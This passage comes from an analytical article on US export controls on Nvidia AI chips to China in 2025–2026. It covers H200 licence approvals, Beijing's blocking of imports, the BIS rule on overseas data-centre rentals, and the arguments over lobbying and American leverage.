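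Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approvals for 272,000 of these chips, or 31 percent. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called their share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Commerce replied that its new rule added significant security requirements. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling.

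If each approved chip counts as one H100-equivalent, delivering them all would have raised China's AI computing capacity by more than 40 percent from its level at the end of 2025. But approval only permitted shipment, and Mathur notes that the committee's documents mark the large orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi as "not shipped". About ten Chinese companies had clearance by May 2026, but none had received any chips. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

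The Chinese government was the main obstacle to importing Nvidia's H200 chips. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cited two unnamed sources who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Another source said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 H200s. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro servers imply a value of about $31,000 a chip, which would make the stockpile worth around $19 billion. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter to October, enough for about 77,000 chips. Financiarul reported that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources overstated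 its size. The sales figures suggest that Chinese customers had bought only around a tenth of the chips BIS approved.

On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without giving a reason.

### The rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia. The day before Kress's announcement, BIS issued a rule to restrict this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. MeriTalk gives the limit as 12 million in BIS's units, which *KI-Chips* says is roughly 750 H100s. Existing data centres that provide large amounts of capacity to such companies have 90 days to get licences.

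BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if they file reports. The US Commerce Department threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions and tighter licensing. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures.

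The exemptions spare much of the lawful market from the rule. They cover computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays, because Commerce says these don't pose the same security risk. The exemption for cold tablets in blister packs had a similar purpose, and illegal drug makers soon exploited it. A Chinese company could likewise claim that rented chips ran a shopping service while using them to train a chatbot. Officials would then have to find out what the chips were doing, which is much harder than counting them.

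Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, complained that Commerce had left the rental route open despite warnings. MeriTalk reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, although Commerce issued it. The prospect of more fees from Chinese sales evidently did not dissuade the Treasury.

### How well lobbying explains the changes

The loosening is fairly consistent with commercial pressure. Huang met Trump and several Republican senators on 3 December 2025 and argued that restrictions only helped companies such as Huawei. Within a week, Trump allowed H200 sales. But the decision also followed trade negotiations between the United States and China, so the chips may have been part of a wider bargain. Nvidia also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*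 reports that the administration never agreed.

The Megaspeed scandal probably affected the timing of the November 2026 rule more than its contents. The rule appeared about a week after the scandal became front-page news, which fits the political model, in which scandals produce tighter rules, but officials could hardly have written its 132 pages in a week. The restrictions of 2022 and 2023 did not need a scandal, because officials who worried about China's military could act without persuading the public or winning a vote in Congress. The same freedom lets a president undo such restrictions quickly, as Trump did with the H20 after three months.

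The model also assumes that buyers want the forbidden product. Chinese companies did, but their government often stopped them from buying it. In August 2025, shortly after Washington allowed H20 sales, Beijing told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s. H20 sales for the quarter were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 results.

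Nvidia had therefore won the argument in Washington twice but sold very little. Its decision to stop shipping Hopper chips in November 2026 cost it about 2 percent of revenue, when it badly needed to repair its reputation. The decision would have been much harder if China had bought a quarter of its output.

Chinese demand persisted. CNA cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules still allow, worth more than $35 billion at list price. Buyers can partly make up for slower hardware by buying more of it, as with the linked computers of the 1990s.

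### Whether selling chips preserves American leverage

Huang argued that China will develop AI anyway, so American companies should supply the hardware. Programmers who build on Nvidia's software are slow to switch, and Chinese companies that buy Nvidia chips buy fewer from Huawei. Sales also give Washington something it can threaten to withhold. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes officials reaching a similar view. They hoped that selling older chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, while a ban on the newest ones preserved the American lead.

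Some evidence supports the first step in this argument. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones, with no significant change in their total number of suppliers. Restrictions can therefore create customers for Chinese industry. But the study counted business relationships and did not compare product quality, and a new chip supplier is less useful if its chips are slower and scarce.

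Opponents reply that the American lead is largely in computing power, so selling the chips gives the lead away. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, made this argument in support of the SAFE Chips Act. A BIS license lets buyers get the chips without smuggling.

Beijing's conduct supports part of each case. Huang was probably right that H200 imports would take sales from Chinese chipmakers, since Beijing would have had less reason to hold them up if it didn't think so. But a government that can block imports can also prevent the dependence that was supposed to give Washington leverage. Beijing accepted considerable costs to do so. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, or about $900,000, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

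Chinese officials also chose which uses to protect. In July they reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, where Chinese chips were weakest. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models.
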